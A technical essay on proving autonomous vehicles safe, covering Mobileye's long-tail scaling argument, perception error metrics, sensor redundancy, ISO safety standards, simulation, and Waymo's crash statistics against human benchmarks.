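Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and driverless systems, has put a number on the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the scaling laws of machine learning. As developers add training data, a model's loss, a measure of its error, tends to fall as a power of the number of examples $T$:

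$$\text{loss} \propto T^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more data is needed to reduce the loss. Halving the loss takes twice as much data if $\alpha$ is 1, but $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, reducing the loss from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, the kind of improvement that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think safe driving needs, would take $(10^4)^{10} = 10^{40}$ times as much data.

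They derive an exponent of this size in a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). It assumes that the model learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. The argument goes like this:

1. A rare kind of example with share $p$ appears about $pT$ times in $T$ steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to $pT$.
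2. Nine steps in ten show a common situation with two equally good responses, such as waiting behind a parked van or going around it. The data contain one of the two at random. These pushes cancel out on average but leave noise that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input.
3. The model learns the rare kind once the signal exceeds the noise, which takes about $1/(dp^2)$ steps. A kind that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many.
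4. Suppose the model has learnt every kind up to rank $i$ in a Zipf distribution. The remaining error $\epsilon$ is the total share of all the rarer kinds, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. The next kind to learn has a share proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, or $\epsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$.
5. Putting this share into the result of step 3 gives $T \propto \epsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Turned around, the error falls as

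$$\epsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 0.25. With $\beta = 1.25$ it is $0.25/2.5 = 0.1$.

### How well the number holds up

The derivation assumes that the rare kinds are unrelated. Their correct answers can be random, so learning one does not help with the next. This assumption makes the proof possible, but it also rules out generalisation, which supporters of large models mainly rely on. The network also has only one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but do not prove, that deeper networks would do even worse.

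The exponent also depends on how the model learns. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that memorises every example and fails only on new ones. On the same Zipf data its exponent is $(\beta-1)/\beta$, twice Mobileye's, and random label errors do not change it if the learner takes a majority vote. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, obtained the same exponent for gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, when $\beta > 1$. So half of the slowdown in Mobileye's calculation comes from noisy training rather than from the tail itself. With the larger exponent, the $10^{40}$ becomes $10^{20}$.

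Nobody has measured $\beta$ for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose 1.25 as an example and noted that the resulting exponent matches those found in practice. They put those exponents below 0.1, citing Chinchilla, a study of language models. But Chinchilla's exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted its results and got 0.35 and 0.37. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the fitted values hardly change under three ways of counting the models' parameters.

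Language can also be used to test the formula, because its tail is easy to measure. The companion post gives $\beta = 2$ as typical of natural language, but Hutter puts it near 1 for word frequencies, as do Kunstner and Bach. At that value Mobileye's formula gives an exponent near zero, but real language models improve much faster than that. This does not refute the formula, because words are not the same as kinds of situation, but it does make the agreement at $\beta = 1.25$ weak evidence for it.

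In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small end-to-end model at Nvidia on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between the position it predicted three seconds ahead and where the driver actually went. As the training data grew, this error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, towards a floor that more data would not lower.

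| Basis for the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed to cut the error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's derivation, $\beta = 1.25$ | 0.10 | $10^{40}$ times as much |
| Hutter's memorising learner, $\beta = 1.25$ | 0.20 | $10^{20}$ times |
| Chinchilla, as first reported | 0.28 | $10^{14}$ times |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.37 | $10^{11}$ times |
| Nvidia's driving model | 0.40 | $10^{10}$ times |

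The last three rows concern only the part of the error above the floor. Even so, the smallest of these multiples, ten billion, supports Mobileye's conclusion. Nvidia's largest dataset covers about 400,000 kilometres, and ten billion times that is roughly the distance driven by all vehicles in the United States in 800 years.

The error floor may be a bigger obstacle than the exponent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by 1% would take 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% reduction 29,000 more and a 5% reduction 273,000 more. The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the error is already close to the floor. But part of that floor comes from the model's small size, since a larger version matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours. In a simulator, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at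 about one kilometre. That test used two quiet highway scenes and a model with no memory of the previous seconds, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from Waymo. They trained 84 models on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. The loss fell as a power law in training compute, and so did the number of failures in simulation. This is the best public evidence that scaling improves driving as well as the loss. However, the failures included runs in which the model travelled much farther or less far than the human driver. The models received objects that Waymo's perception system had already identified, so the study did not test recognition. The curves also level off towards a floor.

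Neither study covers enough distance to measure the rarest situations. Waymo's dataset contains 5.6 million miles. At one surprise per million miles, it would include about six, too few to affect an average over half a billion training examples. The curves show how models improve at ordinary driving and moderately unusual situations.

The target is also doubtful. The loss measures how closely a model predicts what a driver did, and Mobileye's own argument depends on many situations having several good responses. A car can therefore drive safely with a high loss, and nobody has shown that safety requires cutting it 10,000-fold. Mobileye's calculation is a good reason not to rely on collecting more of the same data, but $10^{40}$ is not an estimate of what safe driving would require.

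### Training on named failures

Mobileye's remedy is to search for kinds of failure and train on each one directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. If the car misjudges this scene every time, ordinary training does almost nothing to correct the error, because the scene is so rare that it hardly affects the average loss.

They call such failures reproducible and consider them worse than random ones. On average, a reproducible failure causes no more crashes than random failures at the same overall rate. But it puts all the risk on one group of people and becomes more frequent if the fleet moves to a city with more motorcycles.

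An older method, boosting, gives extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong. On driving data this works badly, because some examples have wrong labels and the model would concentrate on those. Mobileye therefore applies the extra weight to whole scenarios:

$$\min_\theta \max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G(s)}[\text{loss}(\theta, x)]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario describable in words, $G(s)$ is a source of varied examples of it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The search looks for the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then reduces that loss. A single mislabelled image has little effect on an average over many variations.

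An in-house tool called Meteor, built on a vision-language model, carries out the search:

1. It examines an error that the driving model made on the training data and proposes a cause. In one example, the model had trouble recognising people unless it could detect a head, torso and legs.
2. It writes search queries for similar scenes, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
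3. It retrieves matching scenes from millions of hours of recorded driving. If there are too few, it has a generative model produce video of more.
4. It tests the driving model on them. If the loss is clearly above average, it accepts the proposed cause.
5. It adds the scenes to the training data.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) provides independent support for the general idea. It used about 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 types of scenario, and found that adding examples of the rare types helped more than adding data of all types. The curse of rarity also suggests this, since a training set with more relevant examples produces a less noisy estimate.

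Mobileye goes further and describes the tail as "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", which is harder to accept. Meteor starts from errors on data the company already has, and in the long-list world a billion miles would contain only 1% of the kinds of surprise. Meteor can find the rest only if the variations it collects happen to cover them. Mobileye also defines a reproducible error as one that Meteor can name, which makes the list complete partly by definition. But a car might fail repeatedly because of a pattern of glare and texture that no ordinary description would identify.

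Extra training on rare hazards can also make a model worse in other situations. A model trained on thousands of pictures of loose cargo may start braking for plastic bags. The post includes examples of what Meteor finds but no failure rates from before and after its use.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning from large fleets, though it has held this position for years. Ten years earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described cases in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than a modular one.

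### Can anyone get to the end of the list?

Koopman doubts that developers can find every rare case, because ordinary things combine in too many ways and the world keeps changing. For Koopman, the practical question is whether they can catch enough of these cases for people to accept the remaining risk. Koopman expects that to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, a car has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and respond cautiously.

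Supporters of broad training expect a model to handle most of the cases on the list without having trained on them, much as a person can handle unfamiliar situations. Waymo's scaling results give this view some support. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that driving models gain more from extra data if they also learn to predict how a scene will develop, as world models do. But the planner built on a vision-language model had plenty of general knowledge and still added threats in 65% of Waymo's rare scenes.

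A developer can also reduce the number of rare cases its cars must handle by keeping them away from some of those cases. Liu and Feng suggest roadside sensors that cover a car's blind spots. Waymo used a cruder method when it took its cars off the freeways.

These views make different predictions about how quickly new kinds of surprise should appear as a fleet drives more. Hutter's formula gives the chance that the next surprise, after $n$ of them, will be of a kind the fleet has never met:

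$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The table applies it to Koopman's two worlds and to a Zipf tail, with one surprise per million miles in each case. If developers perfectly fixed every kind of surprise after its first appearance, the same percentages would show how much of the original risk remained.

| Miles driven | Short list | Long list | Zipf tail, $\beta = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% | 43% |
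| 200 million | 13% | 99.8% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 0.004% | 99% | 27% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 90% | 17% |

At 100 million miles, the short list and the Zipf tail are hard to tell apart. After that, the short list runs out of new kinds of cases, while the Zipf tail keeps producing them at a slowly falling rate. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for learning in general. The share still to be mastered falls exponentially if there is a finite list of equally common situations, but follows a power law if the situations have a Zipf distribution.

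A company can estimate what percentage of future surprises will be of a new kind without knowing how many kinds exist. The estimate is the share of recorded surprises whose kind has occurred exactly once. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

Deciding what counts as a new kind of surprise is difficult. The list will be short if "hit an object" is a single kind and endless if every street corner is its own kind. A workable rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind if the fix for one would have prevented the other, which engineers can check by replaying both. They would also have to count each operating area separately, because a fleet that starts using freeways will meet new kinds of surprise even if it has already met nearly all the kinds that occur on its old roads.

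Engineers could test broad training by removing every example of one scenario, such as fallen motorcyclists, from the training data and measuring how well the model handles it. If larger models do steadily better on scenarios left out of their training data, a complete list of scenarios is unnecessary. The same test would show whether Meteor's repairs also fix failures it has not identified.

Waymo's eight recalls offer a little evidence. They cover seven kinds of failure, since two of them concern closed freeway lanes. The same failure often happened many times within a recall. There were 16 collisions involving chains and gates, and 24 entries into closed freeway lanes. At least some of the remaining risk therefore comes from kinds of failure that repeat often enough for engineers to find and study. But a fault that occurs once, and harmlessly, is much less likely to lead to a recall, so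 this record would look similar even if the tail were very heavy. A fair count would require the company's internal logs.

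## Testing the perception system by itself

Developers can test perception software without waiting for a fleet to meet surprises on the road. They run it on recorded drives in which people have marked the objects, and count the errors. This costs far less than driving, and engineers can repeat it after every software update. It works for any system that outputs a list of objects, including end-to-end models that still produce one. However, it is hard to work out what the score means for safety.

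### How detection is scored

Detectors usually mark each object with a box, and so do the people who label the recordings. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a detected box $D$ and a labelled box $G$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

A detection counts as correct if its IoU is above a threshold. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the thresholds of two well-known benchmarks as 0.5 for Pascal VOC and 0.7 for KITTI.

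Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the system detects a box of the same size but places it one metre too far forward. Seen from above, the two boxes cover 9.9 square metres in total and overlap on 6.3 of them, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.64. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

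Two ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of missed objects. A detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the developer sets the minimum score for accepting a box. Lowering this minimum raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mean average precision is the mean of this value over all classes.

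None of these measures depends on where an object is or what would happen if the car hit it. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 100 cars and 100 pedestrians.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 90 | 100 |
| Pedestrians found | 100 | 90 |
| False detections | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Mean average precision | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two detectors can get the same score even if only one of them makes mistakes that are likely to kill somebody. For example, detector A might miss ten cars parked 50 metres away in the next lane, while detector B misses ten pedestrians 10 metres ahead in the car's path.

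### Weighting errors by their consequences

Several groups have proposed scores that would separate the two detectors. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the braking or steering it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

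$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t$ the delay before the brakes respond, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian standing 10 metres ahead demands 16.5 metres per second squared, well above the limit of about 10 for emergency braking on a dry road. The parked cars in the next lane demand nothing.

For a missed object, the score is the highest braking demand while the detector is missing it. For a phantom, an object that isn't there, the score is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts, which gives the speed lost to unnecessary braking. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required hard braking, but its score was 26 km/h.

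A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision by steering. In another recording, a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. The braking demand reached the scale's maximum of 10 metres per second squared, but the steering demand was only about 0.5, so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. These are the results for cars on nuScenes:

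| System | Phantoms | Speed lost to phantoms, total | Missed cars | Peak braking demands, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms did less harm because they were milder on average. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, produced by far the fewest phantoms and the worst misses. This may be partly because the test used the same confidence threshold for all three systems, although they calibrate confidence differently.

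The scores are crude. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the recorded car's path, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. The worst phantom scored 200 metres per second (720 km/h), more speed than any car could lose, because the recorded car never braked for it and the required speed reduction kept adding up. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for picking out failures to examine more closely, not for certifying safety.

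#### Training on the weighted errors

Developers can also use such a weighting in training. An ordinary IoU is the same whether a box lies one metre too near or one metre too far, but a box that is too far leaves the closest part of a truck uncovered. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give each point of the labelled box a weight

$$\omega = \left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

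where $\rho$ is the point's distance from the driverless car and $\rho_G$ the distance of the box's centre. For a car centred 10 metres ahead, with $\alpha = 4$, the near end counts about six times as much as the far end.

When this weighted overlap was added to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also outputs objects, with nothing else changed, the collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a 30% reduction. The usual detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer who chose models by that score would have rejected the one with fewer planned collisions. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, but the difference in collision rate is only about one planned path in 3,000. The test also uses recorded drives, so other vehicles cannot react to the planned path.

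They also tested roadside sensors, which Liu and Feng suggested as a way to cover a car's blind spots. Adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5%. When scored with the weighted overlap, precision rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away. When the system used both cameras and lidar, most of the gain remained.

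Ordinary scores still have some use. In earlier simulations by the same group, mean average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, ignoring the sign. A score that also checked whether each box covered its object from the car's viewpoint reached 0.93.

A car has to perceive lanes as well as objects. The Cruise robotaxi drove on with a woman underneath it partly because its map had a mislabelled lane edge. *EPSM* (2025) therefore scores object and lane detection together, and found safety-critical errors in the DeepAccident dataset that conventional measures missed.

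Any such score contains a judgement about harm, like the values of $M$ and $F$ in the braking rule. Volk and colleagues multiply a frame's score by 0.9 if hitting a missed object would have almost no effect, by 0.75 if it might cause minor injuries, and by zero if it would probably kill someone. A frame in which the system misses a pedestrian who would probably be killed therefore scores zero, however many parked cars it detects correctly. These factors are explicit, so a developer who disagrees with them can change them.

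### The argument from redundancy

Scores from recorded scenes cannot show that a car overlooks something dangerous only once in 100 million hours. Developers therefore often turn to redundancy. Suppose a car has two sensor channels, and each one fails to detect a critical object once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

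or once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that a share $c$ of each channel's failures comes from a cause that defeats both. With $p$ as the probability that one channel fails in a given hour, the probability of a joint failure becomes

$$p_{\text{both}} = cp + \big((1-c)p\big)^2$$

| Share of common failures | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
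| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If channels have 1% of their failures in common, they fail together about a hundred times as often as independent channels would. Human drivers in the United States go about 3.3 million hours between fatal crashes, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Joint failures of independent channels would be 30 times rarer than those crashes, but with 1% of failures in common they would be more than three times as frequent as the crashes. Not every joint failure would kill somebody, but the 30-fold margin over human drivers would be lost.

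Common failures also limit the benefit of improving the channels. If each channel failed a tenth as often, independent joint failures would become a hundred times rarer, but common failures only ten times rarer. The second channel is still worth having, since even if 1% of a channel's failures are common to both, the pair fails about a hundred times less often than one channel alone.

#### How independent are two networks?

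Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how far redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed. On their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two perception channels with independent errors would reduce the requirement to 52 million images. If the channels' errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the requirement would be 37 billion images.

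They then measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. It was above 0.7 when both networks learnt from the same images and about 0.6 when they learnt from different ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. Penalising shared errors during training lowered the correlation further but also made the networks less accurate.

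These are toy tasks, and the networks got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong. Some images are hard for any network, which pushes the correlation up. Cameras and lidar also differ from each other much more than two views of a digit do. The experiments show that building two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent, but for these reasons they do not provide a correlation for cars.

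#### Causes that two channels share

Weather is the most obvious shared cause of sensor failure, since heavy rain can degrade camera images and lidar returns at the same time. Radar and lidar can also both miss a stationary object because their software has trouble separating it from the background, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces these shared failures but does not eliminate them.

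Other shared causes come from the training data. If both channels learn from the same recorded drives, both lack examples of whatever those drives missed. Koopman's *Perception Metrics* (2020) gives the example of data collected in cool weather, when nobody in the north-eastern United States wears shorts. A model trained on that data may learn that brown shapes with green above them are bushes, and then mistake a person in shorts and a green shirt for a bush. Labels can also cause shared errors. If annotators leave chains unmarked, a camera network and a lidar network both learn that chains are background.

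Koopman recommends counting each sensor's misses separately, even when the car drove perfectly because another sensor found the object. If two out of three sensors miss the same object, that is evidence against the assumption that the sensors fail independently, and a log of the combined output would not show it. Tracking can also hide failures. A tracker can easily fill in one missed frame in ten if the misses are random, but the misses may all involve the same kind of object.

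#### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Most developers fuse their sensors, combining the data into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that fused sensors complement each other but do not back each other up. Its system builds two complete models, one from cameras alone and the other from radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate test fleet for each. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

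According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of data to validate each update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. This calculation holds if the channels fail independently. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in $N$ hours, a developer needs about $3N$ hours without a failure. A limit of one failure in 100 million hours for the whole system therefore requires 300 million hours of testing, while a limit of one in 10,000 hours for a single channel requires 30,000.

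The weak point is showing that the channels are independent. To be 95% confident that both channels share less than 1% of failures, a developer would need to examine about 300 failures of one channel and find that the other had worked every time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours. Showing that the share is below 0.01% takes at least 30,000 failures, or 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. The developer also can't find shared failures by looking for disagreements between the channels, because two channels that overlook the same object agree.

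Separate channels also discard weak evidence. Suppose the chance of an obstacle is 1 in 100,000 before the sensors measure anything, and a faint camera signal and a faint lidar signal each make one 20 times as likely. Either signal alone raises the chance to 0.02%, below the 0.1% at which the car in the earlier example should brake, but together they raise it to 0.4%. If the car instead brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it has the false alarms of both. Radar and lidar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the cameras have no backup on board for that task.

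Mobileye's design is a reasonable way to build a safer car, and having each channel drive the car by itself exposes weaknesses that fusion would hide. But the design does not justify cutting validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

### When nothing has broken

Car makers traditionally analyse safety by asking which parts can fail. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera chip. But the Tesla that hit a truck near Williston had no broken part, and NHTSA found that its emergency braking had performed as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, in which a system does harm because its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

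The standard asks a developer to:

1. describe what the system should do and under which conditions
2. identify how its behaviour could cause harm
3. look for its weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun
4. improve the system or restrict its use where the risk is too high
5. test the hazardous scenarios it knows about, and search for ones it doesn't
6. watch for new ones after release

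Underlying these steps is a division of all scenarios into four groups, here with examples from Waymo's record and ordinary traffic.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Stopping behind a queue in daylight | Closed freeway lanes, after April 2026 |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | A pickup towed at an angle, before December 2023 |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough. A developer can list and retest the known hazards, but can only estimate the unknown ones, for example from how often its cars still encounter kinds of situations it had not anticipated. ISO 21448 requires the developer to set and justify a target for the remaining risk, but gives no general method for proving that the unknown group is small.

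Moving a scenario from unknown to known does not make it safe either. Waymo's cars were still driving into chains and gates after the company knew about the problem.

The boundary between the two standards is also less clear in practice. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and interference from the environment to ISO 21448. They add a category for faults that combine. For example, a scratch on a lens might be harmless until the sun is low, when the scratch spreads glare across the image. If one team analysed the scratch and another analysed the sunlight, both could miss the problem.

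ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers have to specify, check and maintain data like any other component. A developer derives requirements for a model from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then derives requirements for the datasets. These set out which conditions the datasets must cover, how accurate the labels must be, and how to keep test data separate from training data. The developer also has to analyse the model's errors, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking after release.

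For Waymo's chains, this could mean requiring the dataset to include labelled chains of several thicknesses at several distances. That would address the shared cause in the labels, but somebody would still have to think of including chains. Koopman expected something like this in 2019, when ISO 21448 was a draft. According to the summary of a conference talk on Koopman's blog, the two ISO standards help with control and path planning, but validating learned perception is "more problematic".

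### Can anyone write a requirement for "pedestrian"?

Mobileye argues that perception is easier to specify than driving decisions, because people may disagree about whether a car should yield but will agree about whether there is another car in front of it. This is true of most objects, but less clear for the categories used to predict how something will move. Someone pushing a bicycle could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and in the Tempe crash, the software's predicted path depended on which label it assigned.

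Testers can write a good requirement for detecting a stop sign. In the test by Vassilev and colleagues, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance from 30 mph, and then stay at or above that level. The second condition matters because a car might stop braking if the confidence dropped partway through. A good requirement for detecting pedestrians is harder to write because, unlike stop signs, they have no official shape, colour or size.

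A developer could still require the car to detect 99.9% of pedestrians from 40 metres away in daylight. Suppose the developer tests this on 30,000 approaches, 300 of them to people in wheelchairs. A detector that misses a tenth of the wheelchair users and nobody else would just pass, because its 30 misses are 0.1% of all approaches. The developer could add a separate requirement for wheelchair users, but confirming it would take about 3,000 approaches without a miss. People on crutches, people carrying large boxes and people lying in the road would each need 3,000 more. Testing ten such groups, each in ten kinds of light and weather, would take 300,000 approaches.

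A developer can therefore write a requirement that anyone can test, but cannot finish the list of groups. Koopman suggests measuring how incomplete the list is by recording how often the car encounters something that fits none of the groups, and how often the software reports low confidence. If either happens every hour, the list needs more work before the car goes into service.

Some requirements can avoid the word, such as a rule not to drive into anything solid more than 30 centimetres high. But such a rule has the same limit as a map of occupied space, because it does not make the car slow down for somebody about to step into its path.

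### Simulated sensor data

A computer can simulate 300,000 approaches cheaply and without endangering real pedestrians. The simulation records exactly where every object is, so nobody has to label anything. Vassilev and colleagues ran about 2,000 simulated scenarios, including weather that a test team might wait months for.

Simulated pedestrians come from a library of digital objects that somebody built. Gottschalk and colleagues consider synthetic data promising, but they list the limited number of digital objects and the limited variety of surroundings among the remaining gaps. A type of pedestrian that nobody thought to include in the training data will probably be missing from the library too. If the developer also used the simulator to train the detector, the simulator's flaws affect both the detector and the test, and the detector may pass because it has learnt the simulator's quirks.

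Simulators also simplify the physics. A basic simulator treats a lidar beam as a line with no width, so a thin chain either blocks it completely or misses it. A real pulse spreads out, so a distant chain reflects only part of it, and the echo may be too weak to detect. Rain, spray and wet roads are even harder to simulate. A failure in simulation is useful because engineers can try to reproduce it with a real car, but a pass is weaker evidence that the system will work on the road.

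Engineers can avoid some of these problems by altering real recordings. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 ways of damaging camera, lidar and radar data, each at four levels of severity. The scene, the people and the labels stay real. Koopman's team had earlier added moderate blur and haze to photographs of people. In the worst cases, one detector could still find the person only if the developer accepted 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false detections. Altering recordings can show that a detector is fragile, but it cannot add a kind of pedestrian whom nobody has filmed.

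The best way to check a simulator is to compare its results with a road test of the same scene. Vassilev and colleagues drove a test vehicle with a camera and set the simulator's conditions to match. Detection deteriorated both on the road and in the simulator, but the road tests were few and confirmed only the general trend. Before substituting simulated approaches for real ones, a developer would have to show that the detector fails at similar distances and about as often in both.

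## Showing that the whole vehicle is safe

Perception tests leave out planning, control and the staff who respond to a car's requests for help. A developer can test these together by letting the cars drive and counting the crashes. This works well for frequent crashes, but deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them.

### The rule of three

Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ miles without a death, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is the rate at which

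$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one death has occurred, the 3 becomes 4.7, and after two deaths it becomes 6.3.

US roads have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 80 million, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than average.

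The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it arrived at 275 million miles, which a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes RAND's conclusion that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

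Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week, so they cover RAND's 275 million miles in 16 months. But RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes.

Proving an improvement takes much longer, about 8 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer than average US drivers. Average drivers would have about 100 deaths over that distance, and chance alone makes the number vary by about 10 either way. The safer fleet would have about 80 deaths, just low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

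### Waymo's record on city streets

Injury crashes are now common enough to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. This benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises it for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are not reported to the police. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

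| Crashes with an injury | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94% to −98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36% to −58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84% to −97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | −90% to −100% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
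| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63% to −92% |
| All, including other types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

The intervals are Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact, so they cover chance variation but not errors in the benchmark. One possible source of error is the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark for all injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's total is 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

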